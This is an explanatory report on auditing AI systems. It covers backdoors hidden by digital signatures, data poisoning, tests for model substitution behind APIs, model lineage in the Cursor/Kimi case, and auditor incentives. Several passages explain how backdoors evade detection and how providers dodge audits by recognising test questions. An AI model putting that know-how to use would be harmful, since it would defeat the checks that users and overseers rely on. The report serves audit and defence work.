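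A company that builds a loan-approval model could include a secret way to get any loan approved. It could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which small details to change, perhaps the last few digits of the loan amount. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the company can hide such a mechanism so well that no feasible amount of testing would find it.

Their proof uses *digital signatures*, which websites and banks rely on. A signature is a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The dishonest company adds a signature check to an honestly trained classifier. If the details of an application contain a valid signature, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original classifier.

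To find an application on which the two classifiers differ, the bank would have to forge a valid signature without the key. Having the honest version for comparison wouldn't help. Even somebody who had collected several doctored applications couldn't use them to make a new one.

The theorem has three main assumptions. Signatures must be infeasible to forge, as most cryptographers believe they are. The auditor's computing power must be limited to a realistic amount, since an auditor with unlimited time could try every input. And the auditor must have only black-box access, because somebody who could read the classifier's internals might notice the signature check.

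Goldwasser and colleagues also found backdoors that remain hidden from an auditor who has the complete model and all its training data. The dishonest company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and cheats only when choosing the random numbers the method starts from. To distinguish these numbers from honestly chosen ones, the auditor would have to solve mathematical problems that researchers believe are intractable. This stronger result covers two fairly simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, but not large language models.

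In a black-box audit, thousands of clean tests on randomly chosen applications can show that the classifier rarely fails on ordinary ones. But doctored applications almost never occur by chance, so no number of these tests can rule out a backdoor. An honest auditor who has only black-box access to a supplier's model therefore has to state the assumption that the supplier didn't plant one. That is a much bigger assumption for a bank buying from an unknown firm than for a bank that trained its own classifier.

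The bank could also protect itself without relying on detection, by supplying the random numbers and requiring a mathematical proof that the company ran the training correctly. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach suits a bank that is only renting computers, but it is much harder to apply when the bank is also paying for the company's expertise in designing the method.

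The bank could also alter the inputs, for example by rounding every loan amount to the nearest $100, which would destroy a signature hidden in the last two digits. But a company that expected the rounding could hide the signature somewhere else. Retraining the classifier a little may not help either, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to make the signature backdoor survive such retraining.

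An outsider who can only poison data can't achieve the same secrecy, according to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026). The paper considers attackers who can influence the model only through the labels on training examples, which teach it the rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

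Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was learnable and did no better than chance when it was not.

This result helps investigators more than auditors. Kaneko's defender needs the full model and a representative set of inputs known to trigger the backdoor. A company might have such inputs after an attack, but an auditor checking whether a backdoor exists usually has none. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers, as a dishonest developer could.

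### Private data, stolen weights and ordinary software

A model trained on patients' letters may repeat parts of them to a stranger. An agent can also leak information it never memorised, because it can look up records while it works. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, lists three routes for such leaks: the agent's answers, the requests it sends to other software, and material that carries over from one session to another.

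The auditor can test for memorisation with the records of invented patients. The developer adds these to the training data of a test model, and the auditor tries to make the model reproduce them. To check the live agent, the auditor can open two accounts, put a fake record in one and try to obtain it from the other. If a fake record appears in either test, there is certainly a leak, but real records may still be at risk even if none appears. The risk is greater for patients whose details occur in dozens of letters, because models memorise repeated text more readily.

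Someone who steals a model's weights gets a working copy that nobody else can switch off. The original stays where it was, so the developer may not notice the theft. The files can also be small enough to fit on a memory stick. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model in the poisoning study would take up 26 gigabytes.

An auditor can list the people and programs able to read the model's weights, then compare that list with the access logs. An authorised tester could try to copy out a dummy file of the same size to see whether an alarm goes off and how long staff take to respond. These checks show how hard a theft would be now, but they can't establish that no one has already taken a copy, or that an employee with a legitimate reason to open the files will never misuse them.

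Many attacks on an AI product don't involve the model. The website, the database and the connections to other services can have the same flaws as any other software. Auditors have decades of experience with these flaws. They can scan for known weaknesses, check how quickly the company installs security updates and hire testers to break in, but the scans will miss flaws that nobody has discovered yet. *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, from an industry group called the Cloud Security Alliance, also calls for auditors to confirm that the audit plan covers outside components. This matters when the hospital's agent runs on another company's model, because the hospital's auditor may not have permission to attack that company's servers.

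### What the current certificates cover

Many companies that sell software to businesses already have a SOC 2 report, like the one METR published. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its trust services criteria* lists five categories of control: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report is better evidence because it also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months.

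An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers how an organisation manages information security, much as ISO/IEC 42001 covers how it manages AI. The organisation assesses its own risks and chooses controls to address them, using a reference list. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, including access rights, secure development and the prevention of data leaks.

Both schemes can provide useful evidence about stolen weights and faulty software if the servers that hold the weights are in scope. Neither requires anyone to attack the model. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* gives prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents as examples of risks that existing certifications don't cover.

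AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is meant to fill that gap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. The January 2026 version had 49 controls, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. Certification combines attacks on the agent with an audit by the certifier BSI of the applicant's policies and procedures (BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). AIUC-1's *Security*, a web summary of the requirements, describes quarterly attacks by outside testers.

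The table compares these schemes with New York City's bias audit.

| Threat | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | AIUC-1 | New York bias audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altered inputs** | Not named | Not named | Outside testers attack the agent every quarter | No |
| **Hidden instructions** | Not named | Not named | Quarterly attacks, monitoring and filters | No |
| **Poisoned training data** | General controls on access and changes | General controls on access and suppliers | Part of the quarterly attacks | No |
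| **Leaks of private data** | Yes, if the report includes confidentiality or privacy | Controls against leaks | Seven mandatory requirements | No |
| **Stolen weights** | Access controls, if the weights are in scope | Access controls, if the weights are in scope | Access controls, but perhaps not for the model supplier's copy | No |
| **Faulty software** | Yes | Yes | Scans for weaknesses and checks that the model is intact | No |

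AIUC-1 covers the most threats, but it probably covers poisoned data less well than the table suggests. Testers who attack a finished agent four times a year are unlikely to find a secret trigger. They would need to examine the training data, which usually belongs to the company that built the underlying model.

The consulting firm KPMG (2026) announced in August that its agent platform aIQ Capture had received an AIUC-1 certificate after more than 900 technical tests covering hallucinations, harmful content and prompt injection. Even if 300 of these had been injection attempts and all had failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 1%, and it would apply only to attacks like those tested. The certificate is still better evidence than a SOC 2 report of how the agent handles hidden instructions, because the tests included attempts to make it follow them.

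What a company does with the results also matters. A company could meet a requirement to test every quarter and find the same flaw each time, but its customers would be no safer unless it fixed the flaw. HITRUST, which certifies information security and is best known in American healthcare, has a requirement on AI security testing under which assessors check how often the company applied its process for dealing with the problems it identified (HITRUST).

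Auditors can also rely on other audits. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* lists SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 reports as evidence an auditor may review, along with contracts for datasets and technical safeguards. An auditor who relied mainly on those reports could approve a model that no one had ever tested against attacks.

Government rules on AI security are uneven. *Statement 28* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency says that agencies "must" test AI systems with incorrect or harmful inputs but only "should" have testers try to break their security. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to resist attacks, including poisoned data and altered inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on these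 subjects.

The AICPA, the American accountants' body that sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports, has proposed revising them and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). KPMG expects the changes to address emerging technologies such as AI. The AICPA has also joined AIUC to offer a certification for AI systems and agents, which the partners call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The certification is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that the full launch should come in early 2027. Until then, a buyer who receives a SOC 2 report for an AI agent should ask separately whether anyone has tested the agent against hidden instructions.

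### Should auditors publish what they find?

A report that explained how to fool the hospital's agent would help attackers. Companies can reasonably object to publishing such details, but they could use the same argument to hide embarrassing results indefinitely.

Software security usually relies on staged disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days, after which they will publish it. This gives the developer time to fix the flaw and a reason not to ignore it. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead proposes varying the level of detail by audience. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full audit report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

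Souly and colleagues published the results of their poisoning study but no code or data that might help an attacker. They argued that publishing them would help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker has to plant the poisoned documents first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. This argument is fairly convincing for poisoning but less so for hidden instructions, where the attacker moves last and can keep changing the message until the agent follows it.

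Deadlines are also less effective for AI than for ordinary software, because the flaw could still be open after the 90 days. A programmer can often fix a software flaw completely with a few lines of code, but a model trained to ignore one hidden instruction may still follow a slightly different one. If the weights are available for download, the developer also can't force people to replace the copies they already have.

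An auditor could publish the facts that customers need and withhold the details of the attack. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC suggested classifying AI incidents by details such as the source of the failure, the harm, and the control that prevented or limited the loss. It added that any system for sharing this information would need confidentiality and cybersecurity safeguards. A public audit report could use similar headings. For example, a hospital using an AI agent would want to know that the agent obeyed hidden instructions in 12 of 200 test emails, which version did so, and that removing the agent's permission to send files would limit the damage. The hospital doesn't need the text of the 12 emails, but the auditor should keep them so that another auditor can run the same test when the developer says it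 has fixed the problem.

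## How can anyone tell which model was audited, and what it was built from?

When a supplier says it has fixed the hospital's agent, a second auditor can send the agent the same 12 emails. If the agent ignores them, the fix may have worked, but the auditor may have tested a newer version than the one the hospital runs. Lineage records should establish the system's *identity*, meaning whether the running version is the one the auditor tested, and its *descent*, meaning which data and earlier models it came from.

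A company can be open about which model was audited but secretive about what it was built from. For example, it might prove that every customer gets the audited version without revealing that the model is a retrained copy of another company's.

### What a lineage record should contain

Arnold and colleagues wanted the record to identify the version running on any past date. They also wanted it to state how often the supplier had retrained the service, what prompted each retraining, and which data and settings the supplier used. The record would also include the feedback data the service received and show how its accuracy and safety results changed over time.

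If a hiring tool rejects an applicant in May, she might sue in November, after the developer has retrained the tool twice. To find out what happened, an expert would need to run the May version on her application, which is impossible if the developer kept the version's name but not its files.

Because version numbers were missing from New York's bias audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell whether a change in an impact ratio between 2023 and 2024 came from the tool or from the applicants. They had 25 reports from 2023 and found a 2024 counterpart for only 13. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, and others added new data to old.

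Combining two years of data can hide how much a tool has changed. If women's impact ratio was 0.75 in the first year and 0.85 for both years together, and applicant numbers and men's selection rate stayed the same, the ratio for the second year was 0.95. A jump that large might mean the developer had replaced the model. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that every audit include a version number and the dates of its data, and that employers keep old audits online.

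### Hashes and signatures

A version number helps only if the developer changes it whenever the system changes. A *cryptographic hash* is more reliable because a program calculates it from the file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash is 64 characters long, even for a two-terabyte model. Nobody knows how to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an auditor who prints the hash in a report has identified the file beyond reasonable doubt.

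The auditor needs to hash more than the weights. A hiring tool also has a file of cut-offs for its tiers and code that reads applications. If the employer raises the cut-off for the high tier from 70 to 80, fewer people will reach that tier, but the hash of the weights will stay the same. The auditor can hash every file, put the hashes in a list and hash the list. A change to any file will then change the final hash.

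A hash can't show how much a model has changed. Converting the weights to another file format produces an entirely new hash, just as retraining does, even though the conversion may leave every test score the same and retraining may change half of them. When the hashes don't match, the auditor has to ask the developer why and rerun some of the tests.

The developer can also digitally sign the hash, so anyone can check that the holder of the developer's secret key approved exactly these files. If the auditor signs the report together with the hash, a company can't pass off an old report as an audit of its new model.

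A signature shows who signed a file, but not how the model was trained. A developer can sign a poisoned model without knowing it, and a thief with the developer's key can sign any file as the developer. A company could also backdate a signature. To prevent this, it can post each file's hash at release to a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Arnold and colleagues imagined that suppliers might post FactSheets automatically to such a log, for example on a blockchain.

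### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2. The launch announcement didn't mention that Anysphere had started from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A signature on Composer 2's files would have let customers trace the model to Anysphere, but not to Moonshot.

According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn found out within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local program and read the model's name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl", in an outgoing request. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception with its previous model and soon blocked it again. If the company had given the model a less revealing name, the secret would probably have lasted longer.

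Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged leaving it out had been a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi as the base model and explains that the company chose it after comparing candidates on their coding knowledge and how well they predicted Cursor's own code, among other tests. Cursor then trained Kimi further, mostly on code, and used reinforcement learning to improve its performance on realistic programming tasks.

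Kimi's licence permits commercial use, but businesses with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name prominently. A user quoted this clause in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, and asked why Cursor hadn't followed it. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. That partnership may have had its own terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor broke the licence.

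Cursor said the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power that went into Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. That share doesn't measure how much of Kimi's behaviour survives. A hidden trigger takes very little data to plant, and further training may not remove it. This is a reason to examine any parent model, though it isn't evidence that anything is wrong with Kimi.

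### Component lists for AI

With a *component list*, also called a bill of materials, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi from the start. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both were first designed for ordinary software, but CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added support for AI models and datasets in 2024.

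The formats have fields for a component's name, version, supplier, licence and hash, and can link a model to its parent and its training data. Computers can read the lists, so a hospital that hears of a flaw in a model can search all its suppliers' lists for that model at once. The table shows some entries that a list for Composer 2 could have included.

| Entry | Possible content | What a reader still wouldn't know |
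|---|---|---|
| **Supplier** | Anysphere | Who else handled the model |
| **Parent model** | Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI | What data Moonshot used |
| **Further training** | Mostly code, then reinforcement learning on programming tasks | Whether anyone had tampered with the code |
| **Licence** | Moonshot's modified MIT licence | Whether Anysphere complied with it |
| **Hash** | 64 characters for each file | Whether Cursor's servers run those files |

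A component list is still a supplier's declaration. Software can detect a blank entry or a hash that doesn't match its file, but it can't detect a parent model that the supplier left out. Arnold and colleagues pointed out that a supplier who combines several organisations' models also needs information from all of them. They expected customers to make suppliers provide this information, as shops do with manufacturers. A company that downloads a free model has much less leverage, because the developer loses no money if the company chooses another model.

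Cursor is training new models from scratch, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, so it may avoid the problem of an undisclosed parent model in future. Readers of a component list for those models would still want to know about the training data.

### Proving that a result came from a particular model

An auditor who receives test results from a developer needs to know which model produced them. One solution is to run the test in secure hardware, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. The hardware hashes the model and the test program as it loads them. It then runs the test and signs the result and both hashes with a key unique to that chip. The auditor checks the signature with the help of the chipmaker's public key and compares the hashes with the expected ones. This procedure is called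 *attestation*.

Attestation can protect both sides' secrets. The auditor never gets a copy of the weights, and the developer never sees the test questions, so it can't train the model on them. But both have to trust the chipmaker. Researchers have extracted keys from secure hardware, in some cases by tampering with the machine. A dishonest developer might be able to do the same, since the machine may well be in its own building.

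Attestation doesn't improve a bad test, but it would have exposed the weakness of Landed's bias audit, in which a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. The signed list of programs that ran would not have included Landed's hiring software.

A *zero-knowledge proof* can link a result to a model without special hardware. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor then sends an input, such as a job application. The developer returns the model's score and a proof that the committed weights produce that score for that input. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the developer could fake it only by breaking the cryptography.

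The main drawback is that creating a proof takes far more computing than calculating the score, so the method suits a small hiring model much better than a large chatbot. The proof of correct training that a bank could demand from its supplier takes even more computing. It would also help to establish what a model was built from, but it wouldn't show that the data was accurate or that the developer had a right to use it.

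Both methods cover only the answers that come with a proof or a signed statement. A developer could run the audited model for the auditor and a cheaper one for everyone else. An auditor could catch this if the developer logged every answer it gave to customers and later proved that the audited model had produced whichever ones the auditor picked. If another model had produced 10% of the answers, 30 random picks would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The developer would have to finalize the log before learning which answers the auditor wanted, because otherwise it could rerun just those on the audited model.

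### Checking a service from the outside

Most customers of online AI services get no such proof. They choose a model by name, send a request and receive text. The provider could save money by substituting a smaller model or by storing the weights less precisely, which is called *quantising* the model.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for detecting changes to the model behind a service. The auditor sends each prompt several times to both the service and a reference copy of the model, because a chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary. The auditor then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token.

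Suppose two answers from the reference copy match in 12 places on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from the reference copy and one from the service match in only 9. The test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9, or 6. If the two models were identical, all three averages would be about the same and the statistic would be close to zero. To see whether chance could explain a 6, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

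In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected quantising or a watermark (a hidden pattern in the text) 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much less able to detect quantising that reduced precision only slightly. It could also usually detect fine-tuning on a small dataset, even when the dataset was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

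Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine providers that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. The test had a 5% false-alarm rate, so chance would explain only about one or two of these. Some services' answers differed more from the original's than those of an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. The results don't prove that anyone cheated, because a faulty setting can also change the answers.

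Outsiders don't have a reference copy of a closed model, but they can save the service's answers and compare them with later ones. An auditor could collect 250 answers on the day of the audit and repeat the same prompts every month. A difference would show that something had changed since the audit, but not whether the system had become less accurate or less safe.

A provider that uses the right model for most requests and a cheaper one for the rest is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that calculates how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. After adjusting for how much randomness the provider seems to use, the test counts the answers that are still very surprising. An honest provider may use unusual settings, so the auditor first measures how many such answers the genuine model gives under a range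 of settings, and flags a provider only if its count is higher.

Across 26 honest services, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. In simulations where 10% of 200 answers came from a substitute model, it caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. Two earlier tests, one adapted from Gao and colleagues, caught none. The new test needs the advertised model's weights, so it doesn't work for closed models.

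When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, the test caught 0% of cases with 10% substitution and only 7% with 25%. This is a particular problem for auditors, who often need to tell neighbouring versions apart.

Other tests flag a change of settings as a change of model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports how often a method called IRIS flagged different kinds of changes.

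| What the provider changed | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| **Randomness, slightly** | 8% |
| **Randomness, by a lot** | 30% |
| **Randomness, switched off** | 60% |
| **How much the model reasons before answering** | 61% |
| **The model itself** | 78% |

If ten providers swapped the model and another ten changed only how much it reasons, IRIS would flag about eight of the first group and six of the second. A customer who accused all 14 of fraud would often be wrong, but an auditor might still want to know about them, because a model that reasons less may no longer perform as it did in the audit.

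Providers can also try to evade these tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites earlier work in which they did so by substituting another model for some requests at random, or by recognising test questions and answering those with the real model. Unannounced tests with ordinary-looking questions would be harder to recognise.

A provider can make the check much stricter by sharing the random numbers it used to choose each word. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this makes the model's output almost fully predictable. An auditor with the weights can then rerun a request and expect nearly the same text, instead of comparing averages over hundreds of answers.

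### Testing whether one model came from another

Cursor retrained Kimi K2.5 to make Composer 2, so a test of identity can correctly show that they are different models. A test of descent must check whether two different models are more alike than unrelated models would be.

Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family tend to give similar answers. Their test told almost every pair of 13 models apart in every trial, but it distinguished certain pairs of Llama models in only about 75% of trials. Similar answers are a useful clue that one model was built from another. But Llama models of different sizes also give similar answers, perhaps because Meta trained them on similar data rather than because one is a retrained copy of another.

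Even a fairly accurate test of whether one model was built from another would produce false matches if an investigator compared a product with many possible parent models. Suppose a test correctly identifies 90% of true parents and wrongly matches 2% of unrelated models. If the investigator tested 100 candidates, including the real parent, the test would wrongly match about two of the others. The investigator would need other evidence, such as the file name that Fynn found, to tell which match was the real parent.

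Two models can also give similar answers because one was *distilled* from the other, meaning it was trained on the other's answers. A distilled model may sound like the original without containing any of its weights. An auditor with both sets of weights can usually tell whether one model was built from the other's weights. Fine-tuning tends to change the weights only slightly, whereas two models trained separately from random starting points have weights that don't correspond.

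A developer can plant a *fingerprint* in its model, which is a harmless backdoor. For example, it can train the model to give a particular reply to a meaningless phrase. If another company's product gives the same reply to that phrase, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The developer has to plant the fingerprint before releasing the model, and enough further training might erase it.

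### The House chairmen's report

The lack of lineage records has become a political issue in the United States. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on China found that American companies widely use Chinese *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committees' Republican chairmen compared these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. They argued that models are harder to find than equipment, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

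The investigation covered three companies. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day. Anysphere told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", but had made no decision.

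DoorDash reported using 25 Chinese model families. Replacing one that was part of a larger system could take up to six months, but the company said it could switch most of the others almost immediately. A firm can evidently compile such an inventory when Congress asks for one. However, DoorDash counted only models that had cost at least $5,000 to run, and a threshold like that might exclude a small model that screens job applicants.

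Contracts and invoices often don't show where an AI model came from. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), House committees found that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. An auditor who checked only the companies' suppliers would have missed the models' Chinese origin.

According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report's 12 recommendations include a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. The bill of materials seems useful whatever one thinks of the ban. If researchers discovered a dangerous flaw in Qwen, companies using a renamed version of it would need to know that it affected them.

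A ban would also need a rule for how much retraining makes a model American. The US company behind Composer 2 did about three quarters of the work, measured by computing power. The chairmen worry that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. That is possible, but no one can rule it out for an American model from a little-known supplier either.

A product still needs to be tested even when we know which model it was built from. The chairmen point out that someone can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A good safety result for the original would then be no evidence that the copy is safe.

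### Why companies keep lineage secret

Cursor hasn't publicly explained its silence beyond calling it a mistake. VentureBeat inferred two motives. Investors valued Cursor at nearly $30 billion as an AI research company, and admitting that it had started with someone else's model might have hurt that image. Many business and government customers are also wary of Chinese technology.

Arnold and colleagues accepted that some suppliers would withhold details for competitive reasons. For example, a supplier of software that detects fraudulent health-insurance claims might keep its algorithm secret, but they thought it should still reveal the general type of algorithm and explain some sample decisions. Disclosure can also weaken security, because an attacker who knows that a product uses an open-weight model can download that model and practise on it. Developers of large models face copyright lawsuits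 over their training data, and a complete list of sources could help the people suing them.

These are better reasons for keeping the data and training methods from the public than for hiding the parent model's name from an auditor. A company could give the auditor the full lineage record in confidence and publish a hash of it. In a later dispute, a court could ask for the record and use the hash to check that nobody had rewritten it. Customers should at least get the parent model's name and version, because they need both to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them.

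## Who pays the auditor, and does it change the findings?

Customers who can't see a company's lineage record have to rely on an auditor who can, and the company usually chooses and pays that auditor. The company also decides whether to rehire the auditor the next year, and often whether anyone else may read the report. An auditor who depends on the company for income has a reason to overlook a problem or understate it.

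A developer's choice of auditor can affect the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose auditors weigh the evidence differently, and 30% of them would pass a borderline hiring tool. If the developer asks three auditors for their preliminary views and hires the most favourable, the tool has about a 66% chance of passing (1 − 0.7³).

O'Neil told AlgorithmWatch that this conflict of interest is "hard" because the client pays and hardly anyone understands algorithms well enough to question the auditor. Of her audits, only the one for Rentlogic was public at the time, and the worst companies would never hire her. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), she said she most often loses a job because a company's lawyers worry that if she finds a problem they can't fix, the company can no longer claim it didn't know.

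Nondisclosure agreements almost always cover audits, according to The Markup. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing company Parity, said she had turned down work when companies insisted on reviewing her audit before its release.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that both companies had tried to restrict what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Readers of an edited report can't tell whether the company removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. Auditors can help by stating what the company could change and what it did change, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

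### The Gujarat experiment

The clearest evidence that payment can change an auditor's findings comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant hires and pays. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and said an auditor could lose its certification for a false report.

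Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the system was largely corrupt anyway. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Most of the plants made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

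The researchers worked with the state regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They randomly chose about half for a new system and left the others under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the findings. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit, and re-checked 20% of the readings by measuring the same pollutants in the same places.

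In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers re-checked some plants under the old system too, without warning the auditors beforehand. The table shows the results for particulates (small particles in smoke). "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

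| Share of plants just below the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **According to the auditors** | 73% | 39% |
| **According to the re-checks** | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, those auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this share to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

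Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain this. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or power cuts, compared with under 10% when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. The average reduction is somewhat uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to about 0.11 standard deviations.

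The experiment can't show which reform mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them, and 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The reforms also depend on one another. With re-checks alone, a plant could still look for a lenient auditor. An auditor who was paid more but not re-checked could pocket the extra money or give some of it back to the plant. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

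The accuracy bonus started at the beginning of the second year, later than the rest of the new system. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't assigned it at random, so something else that changed for those plants at the same time could explain part of the rise.

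### What carries over to AI

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because two teams could measure the same chimney in the same way and expect similar numbers. Some AI audits can be re-checked in the same way. In New York, for example, a second auditor could recalculate the impact ratios from an employer's raw records. The city could also assign auditors at random and pay them from a fund that employers financed. If each report had a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsified five reports would have a 67% chance of having at least one of them re-checked.

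Auditors often have no agreed measurement to re-check when they assess whether a large model is safe. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If one team gets a model to reveal a dangerous ability and another doesn't, the second team may be lenient, less skilled or unlucky. Paying auditors a bonus when their findings agree could make matters worse, because each would earn most by reporting what it expected the other to report.

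Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a regulator could plant a known fault in a copy of a model and see which auditors found it. This would reveal auditors who weren't really looking, but it would show little about how well auditors can find other kinds of fault.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, but few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. An AI auditor may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in markets where getting to know a client is expensive.

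Gujarat's auditors also had to fill in a standard report on a fixed list of pollutants. An AI auditor and its client usually negotiate what the audit will cover, so the report can mislead readers even if every statement in it is true.

### Audit-washing and the HireVue audit

In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu describe *audit-washing*, in which a company uses an inadequate audit to claim credit for meeting standards it may not meet. The term comes from "greenwashing". In one of their examples, Google submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services several times in the same period.

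In January 2021, HireVue, which sells video-interview software to employers, announced that an ORCAA audit had found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" (HireVue, 2021). Several publications accused the company of misrepresenting the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems, told The Markup that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing and was undermining the whole field.

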